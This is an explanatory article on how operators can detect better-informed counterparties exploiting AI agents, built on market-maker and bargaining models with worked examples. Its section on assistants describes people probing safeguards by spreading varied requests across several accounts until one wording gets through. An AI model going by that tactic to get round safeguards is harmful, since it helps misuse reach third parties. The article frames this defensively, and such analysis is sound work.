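# How to detect that better-informed counterparties are systematically exploiting an AI agent

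## What exploitation by a better-informed counterparty is

The counterparty of an AI agent that trades, bargains or answers requests is the person, firm or program on the other side of the exchange. A better-informed counterparty exploits the agent when it repeatedly uses something it knows, and the agent does not, to pick the deals that cost the agent money or do some other harm. Economists have studied this problem for decades in insurance, used cars, oil leases and securities trading, and it now arises in software too. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) describes AI agents as market participants that search, negotiate and pay on behalf of a person or firm, and predicts that the incentive to exploit agents' decision rules will grow as markets come to rely on agents. Detecting exploitation is often the job of a company that runs an agent someone else built. *Budget,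 Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), a study of AI bidders, points out that such an operator can read the agent's reasoning but cannot replace it.

### A posted price and one well-timed customer

Suppose an agent is a market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell. For a share whose market price is $100, it offers to buy at $99 (the bid) and to sell at $101 (the ask). The $2 difference is the spread, which is how market makers earn their living, according to *Spread*, a note for investors from the SEC, the US securities regulator. If one customer buys at $101 and another sells at $99, the agent has made $2 and holds no shares.

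Most customers trade for reasons unrelated to where the price is going. Someone who sells shares to pay the rent is an uninformed trader in this sense. But one customer stays silent for hours, then buys from the agent at $101, and seconds later the market price is $104. The agent has sold something worth $104 for $101. This customer is an informed trader, one who trades because it knows something about the true value, perhaps from a faster news feed. The agent's loss is called adverse selection, and it arises because those who know more trade mainly when the terms favour them.

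Measured against the market price, the agent gains $1 on each uninformed deal and loses $3 on each informed one, so it breaks even when a quarter of its deals are informed. It makes an average of 60 cents a deal when one in ten is informed, and loses an average of 33 cents when one in three is. With quotes of $98 and $102, it would break even when half its deals were informed, provided the uninformed customers accepted worse prices to cover the losses caused by a few others. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published a formal model in 1985 that shows how far apart the two prices need to be.

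An operator can find the well-timed customer in a list of past deals by computing markouts. A markout is the gain or loss on a deal, revalued at the market price a fixed time afterwards. On the sale at $101, the agent's ten-second markout is minus $3. Conventions differ. *Public Trader Identity* (Zhai, 2026), a study of a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes every account's trades, also uses ten seconds but measures from the customer's side, so a positive number is bad for the market maker. It uses the midpoint between bid and ask just before the deal as the starting price, rather than the deal price, so its markouts exclude the half of the spread that the market maker earns. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures from the market maker's side, after thirty seconds. When prices are stable, a standing order filled at the best available price should show a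 markout of about half a tick, the smallest price step being one tick. The markout is lower when other traders' orders fill the standing order just before the price moves.

Incoming orders are called toxic flow when the market maker tends to lose on them because the price then moves against it. The well-timed customer's purchases are an example. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, add that market makers may not know they are dealing at a loss. They also cite traders who describe the symptom as standing orders that fill quickly when a slow fill would have been better, and slowly or never when a quick fill would have been better.

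But a trade can be toxic even if the client is uninformed. *Detecting Toxic Flow* (Cartea, Duran-Martin and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2023) defines a trade as toxic if the client could reverse it at a profit within a set time, and a random price movement can make that possible for a client who knows nothing. Zhai likewise uses the word only to describe what prices did afterwards, and does not claim that the account holder had private information.

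If the agent still quotes $99 and $101 to this customer after the fiftieth such loss, it makes matters worse. It is then a static bot, a program that keeps the same rule for responding to others however often it loses by it. Language models can behave like this even when shown their own history. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, bid in 15 successive auctions with a record of its earlier bids and profits in its instructions. In sealed auctions where the winner pays its own bid, the model's bids missed the theoretical optimum by an average of 25.2 percent in both the first five rounds and the last five. No rival in those auctions had better information, and the model is old, so the result illustrates static behaviour without showing how common it is now.

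### Why winning a deal can be bad news

The person on the other side of a trade is drawn from the investors who have a reason to trade, a much smaller group than all investors. Their acceptance of an offer therefore carries information, often unwelcome, about the thing sold. Treynor (1981) wrote in *What Does It Take to Win the Trading Game?* that a trader naturally assumes the other person is a random draw from all investors.

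*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the best-known demonstration, using the example of used cars. Owners know how good their cars are, but buyers do not. Suppose quality, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should change hands. But the buyer cannot tell the cars apart and has to offer a single price, p. Owners keep cars they value at more than p. If p is 2 or less, the cars on offer range in quality from 0 to p, with an average of p/2, so the buyer values the average car at 3p/4, which is less than the price. Lowering the offer does not help, because the best remaining cars then leave the market and the average falls again. If p is above 2, every car is for sale, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to the buyer, so no car sells at any price.

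Akerlof took the term adverse selection from insurance textbooks. As premiums rise, the people who still want cover are increasingly those who expect to need it. Akerlof cited a 1956 survey in which hospital insurance covered 63 percent of Americans aged 45 to 54 and 31 percent of those over 65. The drop is consistent with adverse selection, though retirement from jobs with group cover would also lower coverage.

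An agent with a standing offer to buy is in the position of Akerlof's car buyer, and people handle that position badly. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes a test by William Samuelson and Max Bazerman. A company is worth anything from $0 to $100 a share to its present owners, with all values equally likely, and 50 percent more to the bidder. Only the owners know the value. Most people reason that the company is worth $50 on average to the owners, and therefore $75 to them, and bid something in between. But the owners accept a bid of $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less to them. In those cases it is worth an average of $30 to them and $45 to the bidder, who therefore loses $15 on average. Any accepted bid loses a quarter of its amount on average, so the best bid is zero. Over 90 percent of the subjects bid more than that. In a later experiment, 69 business students played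 20 rounds for money, and only five learned to bid a dollar or less, even though they all saw the result of each round.

The same mistake can also lead a bidder to offer too little. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares theory with experimental bids in versions of this game with different ranges of value. When the company is worth between 1.50 and 6.00 to its owners, the best bid is 3.00, and a bidder who ignores what acceptance implies offers 3.56. When the range is 0.50 to 1.00, the best bid is 1.00, but the same bidder offers only 0.81 and misses better companies whose owners would have accepted a higher price. The subjects' actual bids were even further from the best bids than these predictions. An agent that bids less after every loss can therefore miss profitable deals.

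The winner's curse itself was first described by three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, in 1971.

When several companies bid for the right to drill on a tract that is worth the same to all of them, the company with the most inflated estimate tends to bid highest and win, even if the estimates are right on average. This can happen when all the bidders are equally ignorant of the true value. Thaler reports 48 auctions in which students bid on jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01.

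AI bidders also suffer from the winner's curse. Shah and colleagues gave copies of GPT-4o noisy estimates of a shared value and let the highest bidder win and pay its bid. With four bidders, the winner lost 2.54 on average, and 24 percent of winners made a profit. With seven bidders, the average loss was 5.55 and no winner made a profit. In a three-bidder version, GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model that reasons at length before it bids, still suffered from the curse, though it deviated about half as far from the theoretical benchmark as GPT-4o did.

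### Three causes of one-sided results

An operator who finds that one customer keeps coming out ahead still has to learn why. The customer may know more about the value of what is being traded, know the rule the agent uses to respond, or be better at bargaining.

In the example of the share that jumps to $104, the customer knows more about the share's value than the agent does. The agent can treat each acceptance as evidence about the value and adjust its price, widen the spread, trade smaller amounts, or pay for the same news feed. Negotiating more firmly would not help, because the customer never haggles.

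A customer who knows the agent's response rule can exploit it without any news. Suppose the agent raises both its prices by $1 after every purchase, whatever the size, while the market price elsewhere stays at $100. The customer buys 100 shares at $101, then four single shares at $102, $103, $104 and $105. The agent's bid is now $104, and the customer sells it all 104 shares at that price, for a profit of $302. Two Norwegian day traders profited from a broker's pricing program in much this way. Widening the spread doesn't prevent this, because the customer can place a few more small orders before selling. The fix is to change the rule, here by making the price response depend on the size of the order. The operator also has to compute markouts from an outside price, because the customer has moved the agent's own quotes.

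Losing to a better bargainer leaves different evidence, because both sides still gain. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a bag of rice that the buyer could get elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00. These are their reservation prices, and at any price between them both sides do better than by walking away. A seller agent that settles at $1.10 has done poorly, but it still earns 10 cents more than if it had refused the deal. To do better, it needs to open with a higher offer and concede more slowly.

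The better-informed side can even get the worse deal. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five language models negotiate against copies of themselves, sometimes with one side knowing both reservation prices and the other only its own. In those trials, the uninformed side took more of the gain with all five models, although theory predicts that the informed side should take most of it. An uninformed Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer, for example, captured 70 percent of the available gain. Uninformed agents opened with offers beyond the other side's reservation price in about two thirds of trials, while informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more. A lopsided split of the gain is therefore poor evidence that the side with the larger share knew more.

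The causes can also mix. If the well-timed customer has noticed that the agent refreshes its prices only every ten seconds, it is using both fresher knowledge of the value and knowledge of the agent's rule. Refreshing prices more often would then fix much of the problem.

### Three settings, three kinds of loss

When an agent quotes prices, a loss is a negative markout, which in a busy market is visible within seconds or minutes. Waiting longer does not always make exploitation easier to identify. In the currency trades that Cartea and colleagues studied, 6.6 percent were toxic within one second and 71 percent within 70 seconds, largely because a randomly moving price will eventually reach a level where the client could close the trade at a profit. For goods that seldom trade, the operator may wait weeks for a price to compare with.

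A negotiating agent can lose by accepting a deal worse than its own reservation price or by getting less of the gain than it could have. An operator who knows the reservation price can detect the first loss at once. The second depends on the other side's limit, which researchers can see in an experiment but an operator usually cannot. Losses from hidden quality take even longer to detect. Akerlof's car buyer learns the car's quality by owning it for a while, but a client who pays an expert for a repair may never learn whether it was necessary. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), which tests AI agents in markets for expert services, notes that fraud or negligence in these markets is often impossible to prove.

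In the remaining setting, which involves no price, an assistant answers requests under usage rules that forbid some kinds of help, such as code for breaking into other people's computers. The user knows what the answer is for, but the assistant sees only the request. Someone testing their own network and a thief may type the same question. The loss is the forbidden help and any harm that follows. A reviewer who reads the exchange may spot an obvious violation the same day. If the request looked innocent, the operator may find out only when an investigator traces an attack back to the exchange, if at all.

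The assistant also cannot cover such losses as a market maker does, by charging everyone a little more. Stricter refusals turn away honest users and do not undo the harm from requests that still get through. Banning the offender is also a weak remedy. Shahidi and colleagues observe that a banned person can open new accounts. The person can then spread probing across those accounts, sending many varied requests to find one wording that gets past the safeguards.

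## How adverse-selection models say an agent should update

The principle that a market maker has to recover its losses to informed traders from everyone else goes back to a 1971 essay that Jack Treynor wrote under the pseudonym "Walter Bagehot" (CFA Institute, *Jack Treynor and the Birth of the Quants*). *The Only Game in Town* (Treynor, 1995), a reprint of the essay, concludes that a market maker must impose a spread to survive.

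The essay also divides uninformed customers into those who trade for ordinary investment reasons and those who wrongly think they have special information, as Brigida (2022) summarises in *The Only Game in Town Trader Description*. The market maker gains from both groups, so an agent should not assume that a confident customer is informed.

Copeland and Galai (1983) work out the cost of a quote in *Information Effects on the Bid‐Ask Spread* by treating it as a pair of free options. An option is a right, but not an obligation, to trade at a fixed price. An agent that offers to sell a share at $102 gives every customer the right to buy at that price, and its bid gives them the right to sell. Suppose the share is worth either $90 or $110, with equal odds. A customer who knows the value will buy only if it is $110, gaining $8, so the right to buy is worth an average of $4 to this customer. If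 the possible values were $80 and $120, the right would be worth $9. Copeland and Galai find that the spread should widen as prices become more volatile, and narrow as trading becomes busier and more competitive.

Their model assumes that private information becomes public straight after each trade, so the agent has nothing to learn from a run of purchases. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, let trading continue while the information is still private. Their rule for the two quotes is:

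ask = expected value of the share, given that the next customer buys at the ask

bid = expected value of the share, given that the next customer sells at the bid

Under Glosten and Milgrom's no-regret condition, the price at which an agent sells a share should be no lower than its estimate of the share's value after the sale. A customer's decision to buy raises that estimate, so the agent has to work out before the trade what it would believe afterwards.

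The price appears on both sides of each equation because it affects who accepts, as it did in Akerlof's used-car market.

### Updating on the value

Suppose 20 percent of customers know whether the share in the earlier example is worth $90 or $110. They buy if it is worth $110 and sell if it is worth $90. The other 80 percent buy or sell with equal probability.

If the share is worth $110, the next customer buys with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If it is worth $90, only uninformed customers buy, so the probability is 0.4. After a purchase, the agent should therefore put the chance of $110 at 60 percent. The expected value, and therefore the ask, is 0.6 × $110 + 0.4 × $90 = $102. The same reasoning for a sale gives a bid of $98.

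The agent breaks even at these prices. Out of 100 customers, an average of 10 informed and 40 uninformed ones buy. The agent loses $8 on each informed purchase and gains an average of $2 on each uninformed one, so it loses $80 and gains $80.

After a purchase, the agent has no reason to return to its old prices. Each purchase multiplies the odds that the true value is $110 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each sale divides them by 1.5.

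| Purchases in a row | Chance of $110 | Expected value | Next bid | Next ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $100.00 | $98.00 | $102.00 |
| 1 | 60% | $102.00 | $100.00 | $103.85 |
| 2 | 69% | $103.85 | $102.00 | $105.43 |
| 5 | 88% | $107.67 | $106.70 | $108.39 |

As the purchases continue, the agent raises both its bid and ask prices, but the spread shrinks from $4.00 to $1.69 because the agent becomes more certain of the value. Widening the spread around $100 after every purchase would be the wrong correction.

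An agent that prices every trade correctly, given what it knows at the time, can still lose money over a run of trades. After five purchases in a row, the agent has sold five shares for $525.65 and expects them to be worth $538.36, an expected loss of nearly $13. A static bot that kept its ask at $102 would have an expected loss of about $28. Over many sequences, the updating agent breaks even because its gains when purchases and sales alternate offset its losses in runs like this one.

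Learning is slow when few customers are informed. To be 95 percent sure that the share is worth $110, the agent needs eight more purchases than sales. If the share really is worth $110, that takes 40 customers on average. With only 10 percent informed, the agent needs 15 more purchases than sales, which takes 150 customers on average. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, when the informed fraction is small, doubling it roughly doubles the spread for any given belief and cuts the learning time to a quarter.

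Their model allows only one unit per trade. Easley and O'Hara (1987), in *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets*, added order size as further evidence about the value. A large order is more likely to come from an informed trader, so the agent should quote a worse price for it.

An agent can apply the same logic when it has no outside price to consult. For cryptocurrency markets, *ZeroSwap* (2023) presents algorithms that estimate the outside price from customers' trades alone and set quotes that earn zero expected profit.

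### Why a normal spread can hide informed trading

In the table, the value stays fixed, so the agent eventually learns it and the spread disappears. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (Roşu, 2022) lets the value drift at random and finds that the share of informed traders has no effect on the spread in the long run.

Suppose only 1 percent of customers are informed. A purchase is then very unlikely to come from an informed buyer, which is a reason to change the price only slightly. But the agent has learned so little from past trades that its estimate may be far from the true value. If the buyer is informed, the true value is probably well above the estimate, which is a reason to change the price a lot. In Roşu's model, the two effects cancel exactly once the market has settled. A sudden rise in the informed share widens the spread temporarily before it returns to its old level. An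 operator who looked only at the spread could therefore miss a lasting increase in informed trading. Roşu suggests measuring how uncertain the market is about the value instead.

An agent can also learn from its informed customers. In the simulated market of *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), informed orders hurt market makers most when few traders were informed, because prices revealed little. Market makers' profits tended to rise as more traders became informed, though not at every step. An agent that bargains in private and can't see other deals benefits much less from this effect.

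### Updating on the counterparty

The customers so far have been anonymous. An agent that recognises a returning counterparty can also update its belief about whether that counterparty is informed.

Suppose each deal concerns a new share, again worth $90 or $110 with equal odds, and the agent learns the value afterwards. An informed counterparty picks the right side 80 percent of the time, an uninformed one 50 percent, and 5 percent of counterparties are informed. Each loss multiplies the odds that the agent faces an informed counterparty by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Seven losses in a row multiply the odds by 26.8, raising them from 5:95 to about 1.4:1, a probability of 58.6 percent.

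The remaining 41.4 percent is the probability that the counterparty is uninformed and won all seven deals by chance. Among 1,000 counterparties, 50 are informed, and on average 10 to 11 of them would win their first seven deals. About seven of the 950 uninformed ones would too. If the agent cut off everyone with this record, about four in ten of those it cut off would be uninformed.

The result also depends heavily on the starting share. Seven straight losses bring the probability to 21 percent if only 1 percent of counterparties are informed, and to 87 percent if 20 percent are. A single win for the agent is stronger evidence than a single loss, since it multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. One win after the seven losses lowers the probability from 58.6 percent to 36 percent.

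The agent can turn this probability into a price. If a counterparty known to be informed buys, the expected value becomes 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 90 = $106. If an uninformed one buys, it stays at $100. The break-even ask is therefore $100 plus $6 times the probability that the counterparty is informed. It starts at $100.30 and reaches about $103.50 after seven losses. Because the price moves a little with each deal, the agent never has to decide whether the counterparty is informed. It does have to decide before cutting someone off, and sequential tests are the statistical tool for doing so as evidence comes in. When orders are anonymous, the agent can only estimate the share of informed orders across the whole market, as PIN does.

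Giving each counterparty a fixed label is a simplification. Cartea and colleagues point out that an informed client does not trade on superior information every time, and they recommend judging each trade separately, with the client's record as one input. Urgency could be another input, since Treynor observed that someone trading on news is always in a hurry because the news is worthless once the price reflects it.

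### When the agent does not know the informed share

The calculations above assumed that the share of informed customers is known. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) calls this assumption "not necessarily very realistic". *No-Regret Revenue Maximization in Sequential Market Making Under Inventory Constraints* (2026) notes that a market maker usually has to learn about its buyers and sellers while quoting prices to them.

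An agent can estimate the share of deals that are informed from how prices move after each deal. *Optimal Adaptive Market Making* (2026) starts with a rough guess, records how far the price moves within a set time after each deal, and raises or lowers the estimate according to whether the move looks more like an informed trade or ordinary noise. The estimate is then used to set the spread. With a true share of 5 percent, the paper's error bound implies a typical error of about 2 percentage points after 100 deals. That figure is optimistic, because it is the precision an agent would have if it knew for certain which deals were informed. The method also uses the size of the price move but ignores its direction, so it counts even a large move in the agent's favour as a sign of informed trading.

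An agent can also learn what prices to set by trial and error, without a model of its customers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025) tests this with Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a running estimate of the profit from each possible action. Two programs competed to sell a share to each of a million customers, one after another. Each program usually chose the price with the highest estimated profit but sometimes tried a random one, less often over time. After each customer, it received only its own profit as feedback and adjusted its estimate for the price it had just used towards that result. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each set of market conditions.

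The programs learned to charge more when customers were better informed, but they settled well above the Glosten–Milgrom price because they stopped experimenting too soon. Undercutting the rival was profitable on average, but any single attempt could bring a loss or no sale, and the programs had not seen enough results to find out. The design ruled out collusion as an explanation.

The programs also reacted unevenly to changes in volatility. They soon raised their prices when the researchers made the share more volatile after training, which increased losses to informed customers, but they left their prices unchanged when the researchers made it less volatile. Higher volatility reduced profits at the usual price until the programs estimated that a higher price would earn more. Lower volatility increased profits at the usual price, so the programs still rated it best. An agent that learns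 this way may protect itself against a new group of informed customers but keep overcharging everyone else after that group leaves.

### When no price breaks even

A spread can cover losses to informed customers only as long as uninformed customers are willing to pay it. With the share worth $90 or $110 and customers who are either fully informed or uninformed, the break-even ask is $102 when 20 percent are informed and $104 when 40 percent are. Suppose uninformed customers refuse to pay more than $103. With 40 percent informed, the agent loses money at any ask up to $103 because it charges too little to cover its losses on informed purchases. Between $103 and $110, only informed customers buy, so it loses on every sale. At $110, nobody gains by buying. Sales therefore stop once more than 30 percent of customers are informed.

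In Glosten and Milgrom's own example, demand falls more gradually. The share is worth $1 or $11, and the highest prices that uninformed customers will pay are spread evenly between zero and twice the expected value. If the chance of $11 is 20 percent, the expected value is $3. With 20 percent of customers informed, the agent breaks even at an ask of about $4.08. With 30 percent informed, it can't break even at any ask, so the selling side of its market closes, but it could still buy at about $1.98.

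A closed market tends to stay closed because, without trades, the agent learns nothing about the value. The informed customers keep their advantage until they leave or the news comes out some other way. *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (2010) describes the same problem for a program that learns from its customers: if the spread is too wide, few people trade and the program gets little information.

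The agent may do better by accepting some early losses. Das and Magdon-Ismail, in *Adapting to a Market Shock*, calculated the best prices for a market maker with no competitors after a sudden change in value. When the market maker's uncertainty about the value exceeded about 1.5 times the typical error in a single trader's estimate, it set a narrower spread than competing market makers would. It lost money on the early trades, learned the new value faster, and then charged more than competitors could. A new agent's losses on its first deals may therefore come from learning, in which case they should shrink as its estimates improve. If the losses continue at the same rate, that explanation becomes less likely.

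### Which assumptions fail outside markets

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the market maker knows how likely it is to meet an informed trader. A trading agent can estimate this probability from thousands of deals. A negotiating agent may meet each counterparty only once, over a different item each time, and have little data to estimate it from. An assistant that answers requests has plenty of data on its users but seldom learns which of them meant harm. A wrong starting estimate can change the conclusion completely, as the range from 21 to 87 percent showed.

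The worked examples also treat each customer's decision as a separate piece of evidence. Glosten and Milgrom's model allows orders to come in bunches, provided the agent knows the pattern. If the five purchases in the table all came from one customer who made a single decision and split the order, the correct expected value would still be $102. An agent that counted five separate purchases would wrongly arrive at $107.67. The offers in a negotiation aren't separate pieces of evidence either, since they all come from one side and respond to what the agent said before. Albert Kyle's 1985 model covers an informed trader who spreads orders out to hide among the uninformed.

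Splitting can also make the agent too trusting. A counterparty that wins seven deals through seven new accounts leaves one loss on each account's record, and the agent would estimate only a 7.8 percent chance that any one of them is informed. Probing an assistant from several accounts has the same effect.

Competition makes the break-even price the one the agent should quote. According to *Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (2020), traders exploit a market maker with negative expected profit, and rivals take the business of one with positive expected profit. In a private negotiation there may be no rival, so the break-even price is only a limit. The agent should estimate what the item is likely to be worth given that the other side accepts, refuse any price worse than that, and try to get a better one. An assistant that charges no price can still reason from the fact that someone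 has asked. It should compare the expected benefit and expected harm of answering, across everyone who would send that request.

Finally, the models work only if the true value eventually becomes known. In Glosten and Milgrom's market, this happens at a public event such as an earnings announcement, and Colliard and colleagues' programs received their profit figure after every customer. A negotiating agent often gets no such feedback. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* notes that customers of expert services also lack this feedback, so they cannot punish bad experts by choosing better ones.

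An agent that cannot observe the harm has to rely on someone's judgement of each deal, and errors in that judgement quickly weaken the evidence. Suppose a reviewer labels each of the agent's seven deals a win or a loss, and is wrong 30 percent of the time. Deals with an informed counterparty would be labelled losses 62 percent of the time, and deals with an uninformed one 50 percent. Each "loss" label would therefore multiply the odds that the counterparty is informed by 1.24, compared with 1.6 for a known loss. Seven "loss" labels in a row would raise the probability of facing an informed counterparty from 5 percent to 19 percent. It would take 16 in a row to pass the 58.6 percent that seven known losses reach.

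## How the better-informed side responds to an agent that updates

A counterparty that knows the agent changes its prices after each deal can disguise its orders so that the agent learns less from them, or place orders that push the agent's prices to a level it can profit from. The customers in Glosten and Milgrom's model do neither, because each one trades a single unit at the price on offer.

### Hiding among uninformed orders

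*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models an informed trader who considers how an order will affect the price when choosing its size. This trader and the uninformed traders submit their orders at the same time. The market maker sees only the total and sets the price at the share's expected value given that total.

Write v for the true value, which only the informed trader knows, and p₀ for the market maker's estimate before trading. The estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of σᵥ. The uninformed orders add up to a random number that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σᵤ. In Kyle's solution, the price moves in proportion to the total order:

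price = p₀ + λ × total order

Here λ is the price impact, the rise in price for each share bought. An informed trader who buys x shares expects to pay p₀ + λx for each, so the expected profit is (v − p₀ − λx) × x. This is largest when x = (v − p₀) / 2λ. A market maker who expects orders of that size sets the right price only if

λ = σᵥ / 2σᵤ

Suppose the market maker's estimate is $100 with a typical error of $10, and uninformed orders typically add up to a net 1,000 shares bought or sold. Then λ is half a cent a share. If the share is really worth $110, the informed trader buys 1,000 shares, expecting to pay $105 for each and make $5,000. Buying 500 would lower the expected price to $102.50 a share but earn only $3,750. Buying 2,000 would push the expected price to $110 and earn nothing.

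The market maker would charge $110 if it could see the informed order separately. But uninformed traders alone produce net purchases of 1,000 shares or more about one time in six, so a total of that size is only weak evidence of informed buying. On average, the price moves only halfway to the true value.

More uninformed trading does not help the market maker find the informed trader. If σᵤ doubles, the informed trader orders twice as much, the price impact per share halves, and the informed trader's profit doubles. Prices are exactly as informative as before. The uninformed traders bear the whole loss, since the market maker breaks even on average.

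The informed trader can earn more by trading gradually. With λ fixed at half a cent, a single order for 2,000 shares would cost $110 a share. Buying them in many tiny orders would cost $100 for the first share and $110 for the last, an average of $105, and earn $10,000. A market maker that expects gradual trading responds with a larger price impact. In Kyle's version with continuous trading, λ doubles to one cent, but the informed trader's expected profit is still $10,000, twice the profit from a single round. Part of this profit comes from buying more after uninformed sales have pushed the price down and less after uninformed purchases have pushed it up.

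An informed trader who trades gradually tends to place orders in the same direction from one round to the next, while uninformed traders do not. This pattern doesn't appear in the total of all orders, because the market maker has already moved the price to allow for everything past orders imply. From the market maker's point of view, the next total is as likely to be a net sale as a net purchase. An operator therefore needs records for each account, not just the total, to look for one that keeps buying before prices rise.

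### When using information gives it away

When there are no other participants whose actions could hide its own, the informed side may have to stop using what it knows. Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied this problem between 1965 and 1968 as part of research on arms-control negotiations. The work was later collected in Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. In their basic model, two players repeat the same game many times, one player's gain is the other's loss, and only one of them knows which of several possible games they are playing. The uninformed player sees the other's moves but not the payoffs.

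Suppose an agent sells two products, A and B, and offers one of them each day. One product is underpriced by $4, and the agent considers each equally likely to be the underpriced one. A single counterparty knows which one it is, but must order before seeing which product is on offer that day. If the counterparty orders the underpriced product on a day when the agent offers it, the counterparty gains $4 at the agent's expense. Any other order gains it nothing.

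A counterparty that orders the underpriced product from the start gains an average of $2 on the first day. The agent can then infer which product is underpriced and stop offering it, so the gains end. If the counterparty instead orders at random, it picks the underpriced product half the time and finds it on offer half of those times. It gains $1 a day on average, and the agent learns nothing. Over 100 days, the counterparty earns an average of $100 by hiding its information, compared with $2 by using it openly.

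A static bot that chose its daily product at random would lose $2 a day to a counterparty that used its information openly. An agent that responds to the orders can cut the long-run loss to $1 a day. A counterparty that knew nothing could also gain $1 a day by ordering at random, so against such an agent the information is worth nothing in the long run, even though the agent never learns what the counterparty knows.

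Let u(p) be the informed player's average gain per round if it ignores its information, where p is the uninformed player's estimate of the probability that a particular game is the real one. In the example, p is the chance that A is underpriced, and u(p) = 4p(1 − p), which is $1 when p is one half. Aumann and Maschler proved that the informed player's long-run gain per round is Cav u(p), the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below u. A curve is concave if a straight line between any two of its points never rises above it. *"Cav u" and the Dual Game* describes this "concavification" as the limit of the values of the repeated games as they get longer.

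The curve in the example is already concave, so the counterparty should never use its information, except towards the end. In other games, the informed player should use everything it knows. Suppose instead that one product is overpriced by $4, and the counterparty loses that amount if it orders the product when it is on offer. Ignoring the information would then cost the counterparty $1 a day. It does better by ordering the other product every day, although the agent soon learns from this which one is overpriced. The agent can't use that knowledge, because the counterparty never orders the overpriced product. In games between these two cases, the informed player should use its information only some of the time, which moves the other side's estimate part of the way to the truth.

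An agent can therefore lead a counterparty to hide what it knows only if the agent can act on what it learns. The counterparty may later stop hiding it. On the final day of the first example, the counterparty has no future gains to protect and should order the underpriced product. A long record of harmless deals is weak evidence that a counterparty's last deal, or one worth more than all the later ones combined, will be harmless.

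The result depends on how the players count their gains. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extend the result to a wider class of payoffs, in which players may care about something other than the long-run average. The informed player can still secure the amount given by the Cav u formula, but the uninformed player may have no strategy that holds the informed player to that amount.

### Moving the agent's prices

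A counterparty that knows only the agent's response rule can exploit it too, as the earlier example of the $1 price rise showed. *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) examines when such a trader could profit from a round trip, a series of trades that buys and sells equal quantities. The trader has no view on where prices are going but has measured how they react to trades.

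Take the program from the earlier example again, with larger orders. It quotes $99 and $101 and moves both prices up by $1 after any purchase, while the true value stays at $100. A trader makes these deals:

| Deal | Units | Price | Cash paid or received | Quotes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 1,000 | $101 | −$101,000 | $100 / $102 |
| Buy | 10 | $102 | −$1,020 | $101 / $103 |
| Buy | 10 | $103 | −$1,030 | $102 / $104 |
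| Buy | 10 | $104 | −$1,040 | $103 / $105 |
| Sell | 1,030 | $103 | +$106,090 | |

The trader ends with no units and a profit of $2,000, all of it from the first 1,000 units, which the trader bought at $101 and sold at $103. The three small purchases break even overall, and the trader makes them only to raise the price at which the program buys.

The example assumes the program buys the whole block of 1,030 units at one price. If it bought at most 100 units at each price and lowered its bid by $1 after each purchase, the trader would receive $101,290 for the block and lose $2,800.

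Huberman and Stanzl prove that if trades move prices permanently and in the same way every time, a trade's lasting effect on the price must be proportional to its size. Otherwise, given enough rounds of trading, a trader can make an expected profit by buying and selling equal amounts. If small orders move the price more per unit than large ones, the trader can buy in small orders, which raise the price more, and sell in large ones, which lower it less. If large orders move the price more per unit, the trader can buy in large orders and sell in small ones. Purchases and sales of the same size must also have equal and opposite effects. If a purchase raises the price by more than a sale lowers it, the trader can buy repeatedly and then sell the same amount while the price falls more slowly than it rose.

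A program that moves its prices in proportion to the amount traded can still be exploited if it fills every order at the quoted price. Suppose it moves both prices by one cent for each unit traded. A trader can buy 1,000 units at $101, which raises the bid from $99 to $109, and then sell them all back at $109 for a profit of $8,000. To prevent this, the program also has to charge each order for some of the price movement it causes. Huberman and Stanzl show that charging half is enough, provided the lasting effect on price is proportional to the amount traded and the program treats purchases and sales alike. Starting from the $100 midpoint, with a $1 charge for the spread plus half of the $10 movement, the trader would pay $106 a unit and sell at $104, losing $2,000.

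The temporary part of the price response can take many other forms. For example, a program could charge extra for very large orders without raising its later quotes by as much.

An agent can also be exploited if the amount its price moves per unit traded changes over time. In one of Huberman and Stanzl's examples, the price starts at $10 and rises by $1 for each unit bought in the first two rounds, but does not respond to trades in the third. A trader can buy 10 units at $20 each in the first round and 10 more at $30 each in the second, then sell all 20 at $30 in the third for a profit of $100. This cannot happen in Kyle's model because price impact stays constant when trading is continuous. An agent that updates its prices until it reaches a daily limit, and then keeps trading at fixed quotes, could be exploited in the same way.

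Huberman and Stanzl prove that uninformed traders in Kyle's market can't expect to profit from their effect on prices by pretending to be informed, contrary to what the economist Fischer Black suggested in 1995. A market maker that sets prices by Kyle's rule can still lose money on its deals with a trader who really is informed.

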